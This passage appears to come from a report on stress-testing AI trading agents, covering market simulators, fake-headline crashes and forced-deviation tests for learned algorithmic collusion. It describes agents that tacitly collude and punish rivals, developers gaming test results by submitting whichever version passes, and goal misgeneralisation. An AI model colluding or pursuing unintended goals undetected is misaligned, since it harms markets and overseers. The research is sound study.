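A tester can replay something that really happened, which gives her a realistic combination of events and a record of what followed. This is a good first check on any system, but a language model may have read about the event. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. When Wang and Saxena replayed this report, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the report a hoax. When they replaced Obama's name with "the President", it sold in 96% of cases, so the first version had tested Gemini's memory more than its judgement.

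Hypothetical shocks are useful for testing dangers with no precedent in the records. *Simulating Financial Market via Large Language Model based Agents* (2024) tested an artificial market with an interest-rate cut, an inflation shock, biased traders and one very large trader. *Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation* (2019) describes a simulator that can add sudden "megashocks" to an asset's underlying value. The tester knows exactly what she changed but will only test dangers she has thought of.

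A third method is to train a model on real market data and have it generate new data. *TradeFM* (2026) does this for streams of orders. It injected unusual orders at ten times the normal frequency and observed how the generated prices responded. It also averaged 256 simulated price paths to show the typical course and the spread around it. Generated data can supply far more variations than history, which helps test whether a result depends on the details of one day. But the generator has to extrapolate in conditions far from its training data, as the credit models did at 12% unemployment.

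In an adversarial search, a program looks for conditions that make the system fail. For the simple algorithm that trades on a network's signal, the program could try thousands of tiny changes to recent prices, keep those that lower the signal most, and continue until the algorithm sells. This is the best way to find weak points that nobody suspected, but it doesn't show how likely they are to matter. The search also needs limits, or it will find impossible cases. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that alter a company's reported figures while keeping its accounts consistent, and a tester can require the search to keep them consistent too.

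Reverse stress testing starts with a failure and works back to the conditions that would cause it. It suits a firm that wants to know how much it can withstand. Suppose the lender with two credit models would run out of capital if 10% of its borrowers defaulted. The logistic model predicts that default rate when unemployment is about 9.7%. The tree-based model never predicts more than 6%, however high unemployment goes, so a search that changed only unemployment would find no recession bad enough to ruin the lender, which should make the lender doubt the model. Wang and Saxena's results allow a similar calculation of how many DeepSeek agents it takes for a fake headline to cause a 5% fall in a market. The share of runs that crashed was 2% with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200, so the tipping point in that market lies between 150 and 200.

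### Why a recorded market can't respond

Firms most often test trading strategies on recorded prices, which is called backtesting. The simplest version lets the agent trade at the recorded price without affecting it. A better version rebuilds the order book and removes the shares the agent buys. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which sellers offer 200 shares at $585.94, 200 at $585.98 and 200 at $586.10. An agent that buys 500 shares takes all of the first two offers and half of the third, so the cheapest remaining offer is $586.10.

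The replay then continues with the orders that people sent on the real day. If someone offered shares at $585.95 a second later, that offer still arrives at the same price, although a seller who had seen the price jump might have asked for more. Traders in the recording can't raise or withdraw their offers in response to the agent. Its purchase therefore moves the price immediately, but the effect fades as the recorded orders refill the book. An agent that trains on a replay can learn to exploit this, and its profits may disappear in a market where people respond.

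Replay is still common because the data are real and the method is simple. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026) uses it and acknowledges that it leaves out other traders' responses. This may not matter much for an agent whose orders are tiny compared with the market. But it makes replay a poor way to find out whether an agent would deepen a crash, since the recorded crash will follow much the same course whatever the agent does.

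### How ABIDES lets other traders react

*ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019) describes an open-source market simulator in which the other traders are programs too. The simulator queues messages and delivers them in time order, to the nanosecond. When a trading program runs, it requests the latest price from the exchange, chooses an order and sends it. The order arrives after a delay for computing and for the network. The exchange matches it with the best-priced order on the other side, taking the oldest first if prices tie. The next program to run receives the new price and can change its own order in response.

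In the experiments, 100 background agents made up most of the market. Each regularly received an inexact reading of a stock's price on a real day and combined it with its earlier estimate. It then placed a buy order if the simulated price was below its new estimate, or a sell order if the price was above it. On their own, these agents produce prices that roughly follow those of the real day. When another agent places a large order, they respond to the price it creates.

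A tester can therefore use ABIDES to run the same trading day twice and change only one order, such as a purchase of a million IBM shares at 10 a.m. This comparison is impossible on a real exchange, because each day happens only once. ABIDES gives each agent its own list of random numbers, so the other agents' behaviour changes only if the market does. If all the agents shared one list, an extra draw by the agent under test would shift the numbers for everyone after it, and the runs would differ for reasons unrelated to the order's effect on the market.

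Byrd and colleagues used this design to study an agent that makes one large purchase. Its average profit rose from $2,633 to $12,502 as they increased the order from 30% to 190% of the shares on offer near the current price, because the purchase pushed up the price. A firm that recorded only profit would treat this as better performance. The matched run without the purchase shows how much of the price rise the agent caused.

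Balch and colleagues tested large orders in both a replay and an interactive market. In the replay, the price jumped and then drifted back towards where it would have been without the order. In the interactive market, it settled at a new level, because the purchases had changed what the background traders held and what they were willing to pay. The researchers did not claim that the second result was more realistic, and the two experiments used different order sizes, so the results don't measure how far a replay understates the effect of a trade. Simulators also differ in how long they respond to an order. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) notes that in one widely used type, once a large order is complete, the market carries on as if nothing had happened.

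### Testing many agents at once

*When Quotes Crumble* (2026) describes a typical background population of agents that trade at random, agents that trade more near the open and close, and market makers that offer to both buy and sell. This population is suitable for testing one agent, but it can't show what happens when hundreds of agents rely on the same model. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that a market able to cope with random traders may not cope with traders that all make the same errors.

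In Wang and Saxena's market, how far the price falls depends on how many agents sell and how quickly. For every dollar that the price falls below $100, the other traders buy 80 shares a second. The outside sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes amounts to 200 shares a second, which they can absorb once the price has fallen by $2.50. If 400 agents each sell 300 shares within four minutes, they also sell 120,000 shares, but at 500 a second, which requires a fall of $6.25. The simulated price fell further, by 9.6%, because each agent sold everything in one order and liquidity dropped when prices became volatile.

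A safeguard that works for one agent can also fail when many agents use it. Wang and Saxena gave every agent a stop-loss, an order to sell automatically once it had lost 3%. In 400 of 450 shocks, the price fell by more than half because the first sales pushed other agents past their own limits. When the limit instead stopped an agent from trading, the agents no longer made the outside crash worse. A firm that tested only one agent would have no reason to prefer either design.

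*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of language-model traders in a market from 0 to 100%, with random traders making up the rest. The researchers raised the asset's true value from 100 to 120 a third of the way through, cut it to 90 after two-thirds, and measured how closely the price followed. With neutral commentary, language models kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did. In another condition, every trader received eight comments saying that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error in this condition was five to seven times that of the random traders.

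All the agents received the same commentary in both the neutral and misleading conditions, so the comparison tests the effect of what the commentary claims, not the effect of sharing it. Ross and colleagues nevertheless present the result as the effect of a shared information environment. To isolate sharing, they could give the same misleading comments to every agent in one run and different comments to each agent in another. The misleading comments also included an instruction to trade on the lower value, so the test partly measures whether the agents follow instructions. Each condition had only three runs.

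They have better evidence that agents can share errors. They ran seven models through 64 scenarios and removed the part of each order that the gap between price and value explained. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over N models is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second doesn't. They put the second term at 0.010 and the variance of a single model at 0.021, so adding more models could remove only about half of it.

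Other recent simulators are designed to make the traders more lifelike. TwinMarket, described in *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025), adds a news system and a social network through which rumours can spread. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to decide what to trade but fixed rules to set the price, because language models are unreliable with numbers. These markets are expensive to run, so researchers often repeat them only a few times. *Shachi* (2025) lists a set-up with 50 agents, 1,500 rounds and three random seeds. If such a market crashed in 30% of runs, a set of three runs would show no crash about a third of the time.

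The mix of traders also affects the result. In *Macro Control and Capability Evaluation of Black-Box World Models* (2026), a market of DeepSeek investors scored 0.894 on the study's main measure of capability with a mixture of trading styles, but only 0.358 when every agent used technical analysis, which looks for patterns in past prices. Henning, Ojha and colleagues found in *LLM Trading* (2025) that language models did not reliably reproduce the large price bubbles that people create in laboratory markets, and that their strategies varied less than people's. A firm that uses language models to stand in for human traders may therefore conclude that its agent is safer than it is. They make more sense as stand-ins for a future market in which many traders are language models. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) recommends treating multi-agent simulations as a source of hypotheses, which seems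 right for markets as simplified as these.

### Hall's three proposals

In his 2024 speech, Hall proposed new kinds of stress test. The first would create scenarios adversarially, because managers and regulators can't rely on neural networks to behave smoothly. An agent that buys after price falls of 5% and 10% might still sell heavily after a fall of 7%. A tester who tries only 5% and 10% would miss this, but a search for the largest sale is more likely to find it.

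Second, Hall proposed using stress tests to study an agent's reaction function as well as its losses, and to look for hidden incentives to amplify shocks. For an agent like Flo, his imagined trader that profits from other people's buying and selling, a tester could run the same shock with and without it and compare how far the price falls. A deeper fall with Flo would show that it amplifies the shock, but not that it gains by doing so. In Wang and Saxena's study, DeepSeek agents worsened a crash that began with an outside shock, yet the agents' investors ended 6.9% behind people who simply held their shares. The tester should therefore record Flo's profit too, and repeat the shock in markets where its orders move the price by different amounts. If Flo sells more when its selling pushes the price down further, and profits from the result, Hall's suspicion of a hidden incentive becomes much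 more plausible. Tests that force one agent to depart from its usual behaviour can help with the related question of collusion.

Simulations could also help designers change these incentives. In a letter to Parliament quoted in PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*, Breeden suggests using simulations to explore how agents' objectives should take account of public policy.

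Hall's third proposal was to keep repeating the tests, because an agent that continues to learn may change. New training can overwrite what it learned earlier (catastrophic forgetting), and other agents can influence what it learns (opponent shaping). A firm could rerun a fixed set of scenarios after every update, with the same random numbers, so that any change in the results comes from the agent. It would also need new scenarios each time, because developers who keep adjusting an agent until it passes the old ones may produce one that behaves well only in those.

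## Can a scenario test reveal why a trading system acts as it does?

Hall wanted stress tests to find hidden incentives, including a tendency to collude. Firms ordinarily collude by agreeing to charge high prices or hold back their trades. In *learned collusion*, each firm's algorithm maximises its own profit and never communicates with the others, yet they settle on behaviour that earns more than competition would normally allow. A tester can easily see the high profits, but finding out what produces them is harder.

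Researchers compare these profits with two benchmarks. The first is the profit in a *Nash equilibrium*, where no firm could earn more by changing only its own behaviour. The second is the profit the firms would make if they acted as a single monopoly. The *profit gain* measures how far the algorithms' profits have risen from the first benchmark towards the second. If each firm would earn 20 in the Nash equilibrium and 30 as part of a monopoly, and the algorithms earn 28.5 each, the profit gain is 85%.

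A pair of algorithms with a high profit gain may have learned to punish each other's price cuts with a price war, so neither cuts its price. Or they may have learned badly, without finding that a cut would be profitable. A common cause of bad learning is too little exploration. Reinforcement-learning programs usually try many random actions early in training and fewer later, and a pair that stops exploring too soon may never learn what lower prices would earn.

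Sales records can't separate these explanations, because in every case prices are high and nobody cuts them. Since the records contain no price wars, a tester has to start one to see how the algorithms respond.

### A forced price cut

In a forced-deviation test, testers make one agent depart from its usual behaviour and record how the others respond. The best-known example comes from a study of pricing, not trading. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two firms that repeatedly set prices for similar products. Both used Q-learning, which keeps its estimated values in a table. Each firm chose from 15 prices and stored only the last price each had charged, so its table had 3,375 entries, one for each price in each of 225 situations. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, the average profit gain over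 1,000 runs was 85%.

Once a pair had settled on its prices, the researchers forced one firm to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period given its rival's price. They then let it return to its learned strategy. The rival followed its own learned strategy throughout. In runs where both firms had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54 in the next period, and the size of the forced cut made little difference to this response. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the firm's discounted profits by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

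Prices might also fall and recover if the two strategies simply drifted back to their earlier prices after any disturbance, but the researchers' smaller price cuts count against this. After a small cut, both firms lowered their prices further in the next period, whereas drifting back would have raised them. Even the firm that had made the cut lowered its price again as soon as its strategy regained control, although its rival's price had still been high. That makes sense if the strategy had adapted to the price war that normally follows a cut.

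Calvano and colleagues tested the other explanations separately. To check for poor learning, they calculated the best reply to each rival's final strategy. Both firms were playing their best reply in about half of the runs, and on average the firms gave up only about 0.2% of their profit by not playing it. If too little exploration had been keeping prices high, more exploration should have lowered the profit gain, but up to a point it tended to raise it.

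They then removed or weakened the conditions that punishment depends on. A firm without memory can't respond to a price cut, and a firm that cares little about later profits has little to lose in a price war. Firms without memory earned only slightly more than they would have under competition. When the researchers weighted next period's profit at just 35% of this period's, the profit gain fell to 16%, and much of that could have come from limiting firms to a coarse list of prices.

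### High prices without punishment

Results for newer algorithms are more mixed. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, put two firms that used soft actor-critic into the same kind of pricing market. Soft actor-critic uses neural networks and can choose any price within a range. It could learn to collude within 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for Q-learning. Over 100 runs, the profit gain averaged about 30%.

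Frick stopped the algorithms from learning, let them play for 50 periods and then forced one to undercut the other. Undercutting did not raise profit in 36% of these tests (95% confidence interval 30% to 43%). In those tests, the rival punished the cut for one period, and then the two firms matched each other's prices and gradually raised them back to where they started. Where undercutting did raise profit, the gain was usually very small. The median gain across all the tests was about 0.003% of profit.

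The 36% does not quite measure how often the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts. After only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, 41% of forced cuts were already unprofitable. In a competitive equilibrium, each firm charges its best price given the other's, so a cut loses money even if the rival ignores it. An unprofitable cut is therefore evidence of punishment only if it would have been profitable had the rival not responded. Frick also looked at prices and at the rival's response, so his evidence of punishment in the successful runs is reasonably strong.

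He also tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that adjusts the policy directly. It reached a profit gain of more than 80% in about 5,000 periods, but by charging high prices whatever the rival charged. Nothing therefore protected the PPO firms from a competitor who undercut them, though someone judging by profits would have taken them for the most successful colluders in the study.

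Forcing price rises as well as cuts helps distinguish copying from punishment. A firm that copies its rival's last price will follow it up or down, while a firm that punishes any departure from the usual price will lower its own price in both cases. Frick's firms remembered only the last two prices, so he could chart how one pair would respond to every possible combination. Each firm tended to charge a low price after its rival had charged a low one and a high price after a high one, which is closer to copying. The chart also showed that prices could settle at two points, one high and one near the competitive level. Prices returned to the high point after a small departure from it, but a large departure sent them to the low point permanently. Testing only small cuts would therefore have wrongly suggested that this pair always returned to high prices.

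Some algorithms reach high prices even though they cannot punish a rival. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) studied bandit algorithms, which keep an average of what each action has earned and mostly choose the action with the best average. These algorithms never learned what the rival charged, or even that a rival existed.

Suppose two such firms choose between a high and a low price. Each earns 0.6 if both go high and 0.3 if both go low. If they differ, the firm with the low price earns 1 and the other earns nothing. The low price earns more whatever the rival does. But if the two algorithms are identical and contain no randomness, they always make the same choice. Each firm then records an average of 0.6 for the high price and 0.3 for the low one, so both go high. The high price still looks better if the rival happens to match each choice only 80%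 of the time, since it averages 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and the low price averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44.

Douglas and colleagues proved that identical bandits without randomness always end up at high prices, while those that keep making random choices at a constant rate never stay there in the long run. Bandits whose randomness fades may or may not end up at high prices. A forced-deviation test should distinguish these bandits from Calvano's algorithms. If a bandit has averaged 0.6 over 10,000 rounds at the high price, one round with no profit lowers the average to 0.59994, so it will keep charging the high price.

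A regulator who only has data from a real market can't run this test. Frick cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and co-authors, which found that margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one station adopted one. Learned punishment would produce this pattern, but so could algorithms that had become synchronized like the bandits.

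### Caution in a noisy market

All of these results are about pricing. Financial markets differ in that traders rarely see each other's orders, and many people trade for reasons unrelated to an asset's value. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) built a simulated market with these features in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*.

The speculators know what an asset will be worth at the end of the period, and their orders move its price. Suppose the asset is worth 12 more than usual, and each unit anyone buys raises its price by 1. Two speculators, A and B, decide how much to buy.

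| | A buys | B buys | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| A buys more | 4.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 20.25 | 13.5 |

Trading systems A and B each earn more if both limit their buying, but each could then gain by buying more. B can't see A's order. If nobody else is trading, B can still infer that A bought too much when the price rises by 7.5 instead of 6. If other people's orders move the price up and down by 50, B can infer almost nothing from that difference.

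Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning algorithms. Each algorithm observed the asset's current value, previous value and previous price. Random trading was a thousand times larger in one set of markets than in another. The algorithms learned to limit their trading in both sets, but for different reasons.

When there was little random trading, and many investors ignored news and bought when prices were low, the algorithms learned a *price-trigger strategy*. They traded cautiously as long as the last price had moved only moderately in response to the asset's value. After a large move, they all switched to aggressive trading for a while, which wiped out the extra profits. Economists had described this strategy in the 1980s as a way for firms to sustain collusion when they can't observe one another.

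When random trading was high, no algorithm could tell from the price what the others had done. Their caution came from a bias in how they learned. Suppose an aggressive trade earns either 60 or −40, depending on what the random traders do, for an average of 10, while a cautious trade always earns 8. The algorithm starts with the correct estimates and gives each new result a weight of 0.1. (The researchers used 0.01, which slows the process.) After a bad result, its estimate for aggressive trading falls to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5, which is below 8, so it switches to cautious trades and no longer collects the results that would correct the mistake. After a good result, the estimate rises to 15, so the algorithm keeps trading aggressively and further results bring the estimate back down. Underestimates therefore tend to last longer than overestimates, and more and more algorithms end up too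 cautious. They all profit from this because none of them pushes the price very far.

Dou and colleagues call the price-trigger mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the learning bias "artificial stupidity". Both made the market less liquid and its prices less accurate, so a tester who measured only these effects could not tell which mechanism had caused them. But the two respond differently when the tester changes the market or the algorithms.

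| Change | Price-trigger strategies | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Less random trading | More collusion | Less collusion |
| More weight on future profits | More collusion | Little effect |
| More speculators | Less collusion | Less collusion |

A tester could therefore retrain the agents with less random trading and see whether their excess profits rise or fall. Adding more speculators would not help distinguish the two mechanisms, since it reduces collusion under both. These tests require a simulator, because nobody can turn down the random trading on a live exchange. The algorithms also learned extremely slowly, taking between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, so the study is better evidence that both mechanisms can arise than that either is common today.

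### Ten pairs of agents selling the same asset

*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) reports the most detailed forced-deviation test of trading agents. Two agents must each sell 100 units of the same asset within ten periods, and the price starts at 10. They submit orders at the same time and receive the same price. Each unit that either agent sells lowers the price in that period by 0.002 and all later prices by 0.001. An agent's cost is how much less it receives than if it had sold everything at 10.

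If both agents sell ten units in every period, each has a cost of 13. An agent can lower its cost by selling earlier, before its rival's sales have pushed the price down, but this raises the rival's cost. The table shows what happens if agent A moves one unit from period 10 to period 1, and agent B then moves two units from period 10 to period 2.

| | A's cost | B's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both sell evenly | 13.000 | 13.000 |
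| A sells one unit earlier | 12.913 | 13.090 |
| B responds by selling two units earlier | 13.075 | 12.946 |

Koulouris and Campajola trained ten pairs of agents with PPO for 40,000 episodes each, where an episode is one complete sale. Each agent's neural network received the prices so far in the episode and the agent's own past trades, but not the rival's trades, holding or profits. An agent could therefore detect that its rival was selling faster only through the price. The researchers then froze the networks and ran 500 test episodes for each pair. In all ten pairs, both agents had lower costs than in the Nash equilibrium, but higher costs than if both had sold evenly. They had learned to sell more slowly at the start than competition would lead them to.

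Too little exploration is unlikely to explain the agents' behavior. In training, they tried trades both larger and smaller than the equilibrium trade at every step where they had a choice, and their joint costs repeatedly came close to the equilibrium level. They therefore came close to the competitive outcome and then moved away from it.

To find a deviation worth testing, the researchers averaged the trained agents' selling schedules and made a fixed seller that followed this average whatever happened. They trained ten new agents against it, and all ten found a cheaper way to sell. This shows that departing from the usual schedule lowers the cost of selling if the rival doesn't respond, and checking this guards against the ambiguity in Frick's 36%.

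They then returned to the original pairs and forced one agent to make the first trade of this cheaper schedule, before letting it follow its own learned policy again from period 2 onwards. The rival, which could see the effect on the price only from period 2, sold more than usual in periods 2 to 5 and less later on. All ten pairs showed this pattern on average. The faster selling lowered the price while the deviating agent still had most of its units to sell. In every pair, the deviating agent had a higher cost than if the rival had kept to its usual schedule. The rival's own cost barely changed.

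The first of two checks asks whether this punishment outweighs the gain from deviating. It compares three versions of the same episode. C_B is the deviating agent's cost when nobody forces a trade, C₀ is its cost when it makes the forced trade and the rival keeps to its usual schedule, and C_R is its cost when the rival responds as it has learned to. The gain and the loss are

G = C_B − C₀ and H = C_R − C₀

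In the worked example, G is 13 − 12.913 = 0.087 and H is 13.075 − 12.913 = 0.162, so the deviation doesn't pay. The researchers found that G was positive and H was larger than G in all 10,000 cases, which came from running 500 episodes for each of ten pairs and each choice of which agent to force. These cases are far from independent, because the price had almost no random movement and the agents no longer made random choices, so the episodes within each set of 500 were nearly identical. It would be fairer to count them as twenty separate results, all in the same direction, which is still convincing.

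Koulouris and Campajola also checked the size of the rival's response. They measured what share of its units the rival sold at a different time from usual, then calculated the smallest share that could have cost the deviating agent as much as it had gained, allowing for changes in that agent's own later trades. The actual share was larger in every pair. This confirms that the change in timing was big enough to explain the loss, but it isn't separate evidence of punishment, because the formula for price impact means that any response that passes the first check must also pass this one.

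The gains and losses in this test were probably well under 1% of the agents' costs. Each agent has 100 units to sell, and the researchers' chart shows the rival's extra sales in hundredths of a unit. Under their price-impact formula, moving a tenth of a unit from the last period to the second raises the other agent's cost by about 0.008, on a total of roughly 13.

Such small responses are possible because the researchers set random price movements almost to zero, with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁹ per period. Selling one extra unit lowers later prices by 0.001, a million times as much, so the rival can detect even a tiny change in the other agent's selling. With random movements of 0.001 per period, only 0.01% of the starting price, a one-unit change would already be hard to notice. Dou and colleagues found price-trigger strategies in quiet markets and learning bias in noisy ones, so the kind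 of punishment seen here may well disappear under realistic conditions, even if the agents keep selling slowly. Koulouris and Campajola suggest testing stronger price noise next.

They also looked for the same behaviour during training. Opening trades close to the one they later forced became more common until around episode 18,000 and then rarer. Cases in which the rival responded with extra sales followed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that the agents gradually learned from punishment not to deviate. That is plausible, but the agents' random exploration also shrank over the first 30,000 episodes, which would probably have made such trades rarer anyway.

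### Retaliation or a profitable reply?

A firm often does best to cut its price when a competitor does, just to keep its customers. Similarly, a trader can benefit from selling before the price falls further when another trader sells early. A rival's response to a forced deviation might therefore have nothing to do with punishment. In the worked example, agent B's response raises A's cost by 0.162, but it also lowers B's own cost from 13.090 to 12.946. An agent that optimized only its own sale, and had never learned to punish, would have good reason to make the same trades.

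An unprofitable deviation doesn't settle this, because a rival acting in its own interest can also wipe out the gain. A tester needs to know whether the rival could have done better with a milder response. Koulouris and Campajola sampled alternative selling schedules for the rival from thousands close to its usual one. They forced the same first trade and let the deviating agent adjust its later trades as before. The alternatives gave the rival a lower cost than its learned response and did less damage to the deviating agent, so the rival's behaviour was harsher than profit alone would explain.

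In Calvano's study, the overshooting after small price cuts is suggestive but doesn't answer the objection as directly. A tester could answer it by calculating the rival's most profitable reply over all the following periods and comparing that with its actual reply. The comparison has to cover the whole recovery because a harsh reply that looks costly over one period may still be profitable overall if it restores high prices sooner. The selling game makes this easier because it ends after ten periods.

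Each episode begins with no memory of the last, and an agent's reward is its own result in that episode. The rival's harsh response is a mistake by that measure, since a milder one would have earned it more. But the harsh response also makes deviating unprofitable for the other agent, so training discourages that agent from deviating. The rival may thus punish in effect without any tendency to seek deterrence. It might have had too little practice in these situations to find the best reply, and the test with alternative schedules can't rule that out.

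### What counts as a reason

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, a Bloomberg Law column, Brown (2025) objects to calling any of this collusion. He argues that collusion requires a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues say at the outset that their algorithms had no agreement, communication or intent. He has a point about the word, and whether there was an agreement matters a great deal under current competition law. But a forced-deviation test doesn't measure intent, and its result is the same whatever the behaviour is called.

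For a system like this, a *reason* is a stable pattern of responses that appears when testers intervene. Suppose a tester says that two agents sell slowly because faster selling would bring retaliation. She is predicting that if she forces one agent to sell faster, the other will speed up and the first will lose more than it gained. She is also predicting that agents unable to retaliate would stop holding back. Any of these predictions could fail, but an earlier study by Koulouris and Campajola supports the last one. Agents that could read the history of prices and their own trades reached low costs more often and more persistently than agents that could not. Making agents respond more strongly to the current price did not have the same effect.

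A reason in this sense explains less than the word usually implies. Many different objectives could produce the same responses, and a pattern found in ten pairs of agents may not hold for an eleventh pair trained differently. A written statement of motives, such as one from a language-model trader, would be a separate kind of evidence and would need testing against the agent's behaviour.

The most direct way to confirm such a reason is to remove it and see whether the behaviour changes. Koulouris and Campajola describe a 2026 study in which Sivachandran and Paleja did this in simulated competition over prices and quantities. Sivachandran and Paleja trained agents with a penalty for changing their behaviour in response to past events, and with artificial examples of deviations that went unpunished. Collusion fell, and the agents retaliated less strongly in forced-deviation tests. If high profits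 had come only from a learning bias, weakening the retaliation should have had little effect on profits.

The right remedy also depends on the reason for the behaviour. Penalising retaliation might stop collusion between agents that rely on price triggers, but it would not correct agents that have wrongly learned to avoid aggressive trades. Those agents need more experience of such trades in training. Some economists have proposed banning pricing algorithms from responding to competitors' prices, which would remove the kind of punishment that Calvano and colleagues found. Douglas and colleagues warn that such a ban may not prevent collusion, because their bandit algorithms reached high prices without ever seeing a competitor's price.

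## What can stay hidden after a system passes its tests?

A firm can correct a bad tendency, such as retaliation, only after somebody has found it. Suppose a bank runs a trading agent through 300 scenarios and the agent never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. When p is 1%, that chance is 4.9%, so the bank can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of scenarios gives roughly the same limit. An agent that meets 500 such situations a day could still average up to five failures a day.

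This calculation assumes that the scenarios are independent and come from the same distribution as the situations the agent will face. Three hundred variations on one crash are closer to a single test than to three hundred. Hall's example of the wrong distribution is the hedge fund LTCM, which almost collapsed after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. Its risk calculations had used no data from earlier volatile periods such as 1987.

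### Rare combinations

Suppose an agent sells its whole portfolio only under one combination of ten yes-or-no conditions, such as a thin market, a falling dollar and a recent loss. If the conditions are independent and each has a 50% chance of holding, the combination appears on average once in 1,024 scenarios. A tester who runs 300 random scenarios has about a 75% chance of missing it, and would need to run about 3,070 for a 95% chance of seeing it.

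If a tester knows which ten conditions matter, she can run all 1,024 combinations. With twenty conditions there are more than a million, so she needs an adversarial search. Suppose each condition in the dangerous combination makes the agent sell a little more. The search can run one scenario, change the twenty conditions one at a time and keep each change that increases selling, which takes 21 runs. But if the agent trades normally until all the conditions are in place, partial combinations don't increase selling, and the search does no better than trying combinations at random. It also can't vary a condition that isn't in the simulator.

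Repeated testing can also hide a system's failure rate. Suppose developers build 20 versions of an agent, each with a true failure rate of 1%. Each version has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 scenarios, so there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. The developers could submit that version with a perfect test record, although it is no better than the others.

The usual remedy is to hold some scenarios back until the developers have finished, then run the final version on them once. Another is to record every attempt and correct the result for the number of attempts. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) reports that research on trading strategies discovered by language models sometimes uses held-out data, but that no known study makes this correction. Held-out scenarios lose their value once developers have used the results to change the agent. They also usually come from the same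 generator as the others, so they leave out the same things.

### The right actions for the wrong goal

An agent may pass its tests because two goals lead to the same actions in every situation it has met, as objectives A and B did until a crisis. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when such an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea to any learning system and adds the condition that the system could have achieved the intended goal.

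In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to run past obstacles in a video game and collect a coin, its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Tests that kept the coin at the end would have missed this, because the agent would have scored very well.

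Further experiments suggested that the agent had learned to move right rather than to head for the wall at the end. The part of the network that chose actions and the part that estimated future reward, called the value function, had learned different stand-ins for the coin. An analyst who read the value function correctly could therefore still have been wrong about what the agent would do.

A trading agent could learn a similar shortcut. If every share that fell sharply in its training data soon recovered, "buy undervalued shares" and "buy shares that have just fallen" would lead to the same purchases. The two goals would lead to different purchases when a share fell because the company had faked its profits.

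The closest evidence from finance concerns language-model agents that pick stocks. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) points out that an agent with no skill in choosing companies may still earn a good return, because the market rose or because it consistently favoured one type of share. If the market rises 20%, an agent holding shares that typically move 1.1 times as much gains 22%, and it would lose 22% in a 20% fall. The study therefore separates returns due to the market and investment style from those specific to each stock. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found that most of the agents' returns on Chinese stocks came from the market and style. This shows that an agent can score well for reasons other than the skill the test was supposed to measure. It doesn't prove goal misgeneralisation, because it doesn't establish what the agents were pursuing.

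One remedy is to include training situations that separate the goals. In the coin game, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. The share needed varies, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent searching mazes for cheese needed about 10% in one game and 1% in another. The paper also proved that training can leave the wrong goal in place if such situations are rare enough. When scores run from 0 to 1 and only 1% of situations separate the goals, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops slightly short of perfection may never correct it.

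Their remedy is to search for situations with high *regret*, which is the gap between the best possible result and the agent's result.

| Scenario | Agent's loss | Smallest possible loss | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| General crash | £40 million | £39 million | £1 million |
| One fraudulent company | £30 million | £2 million | £28 million |

Stress testing for the largest loss would identify the general crash, even though the agent did nearly as well there as anyone could. The fraudulent company, where the agent's shortcut fails, would turn up in a search for regret, which is the gap between the agent's result and the best achievable one.

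The best version of this search taught agents the intended goal in all three maze games, even when revealing situations made up only 1 in 100,000 of the original training levels. But that version used a program that calculated the best possible result in every maze. When the researchers had to estimate that result from the agent's own attempts, the method did worse than ordinary random training in the most complex game. Nobody can calculate the best possible result in a real market crash, because it depends on how other traders respond. The method also depends on the reward being right in unusual situations, but a firm may not have decided what it wants its agent to do in them.

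### When real traders adapt

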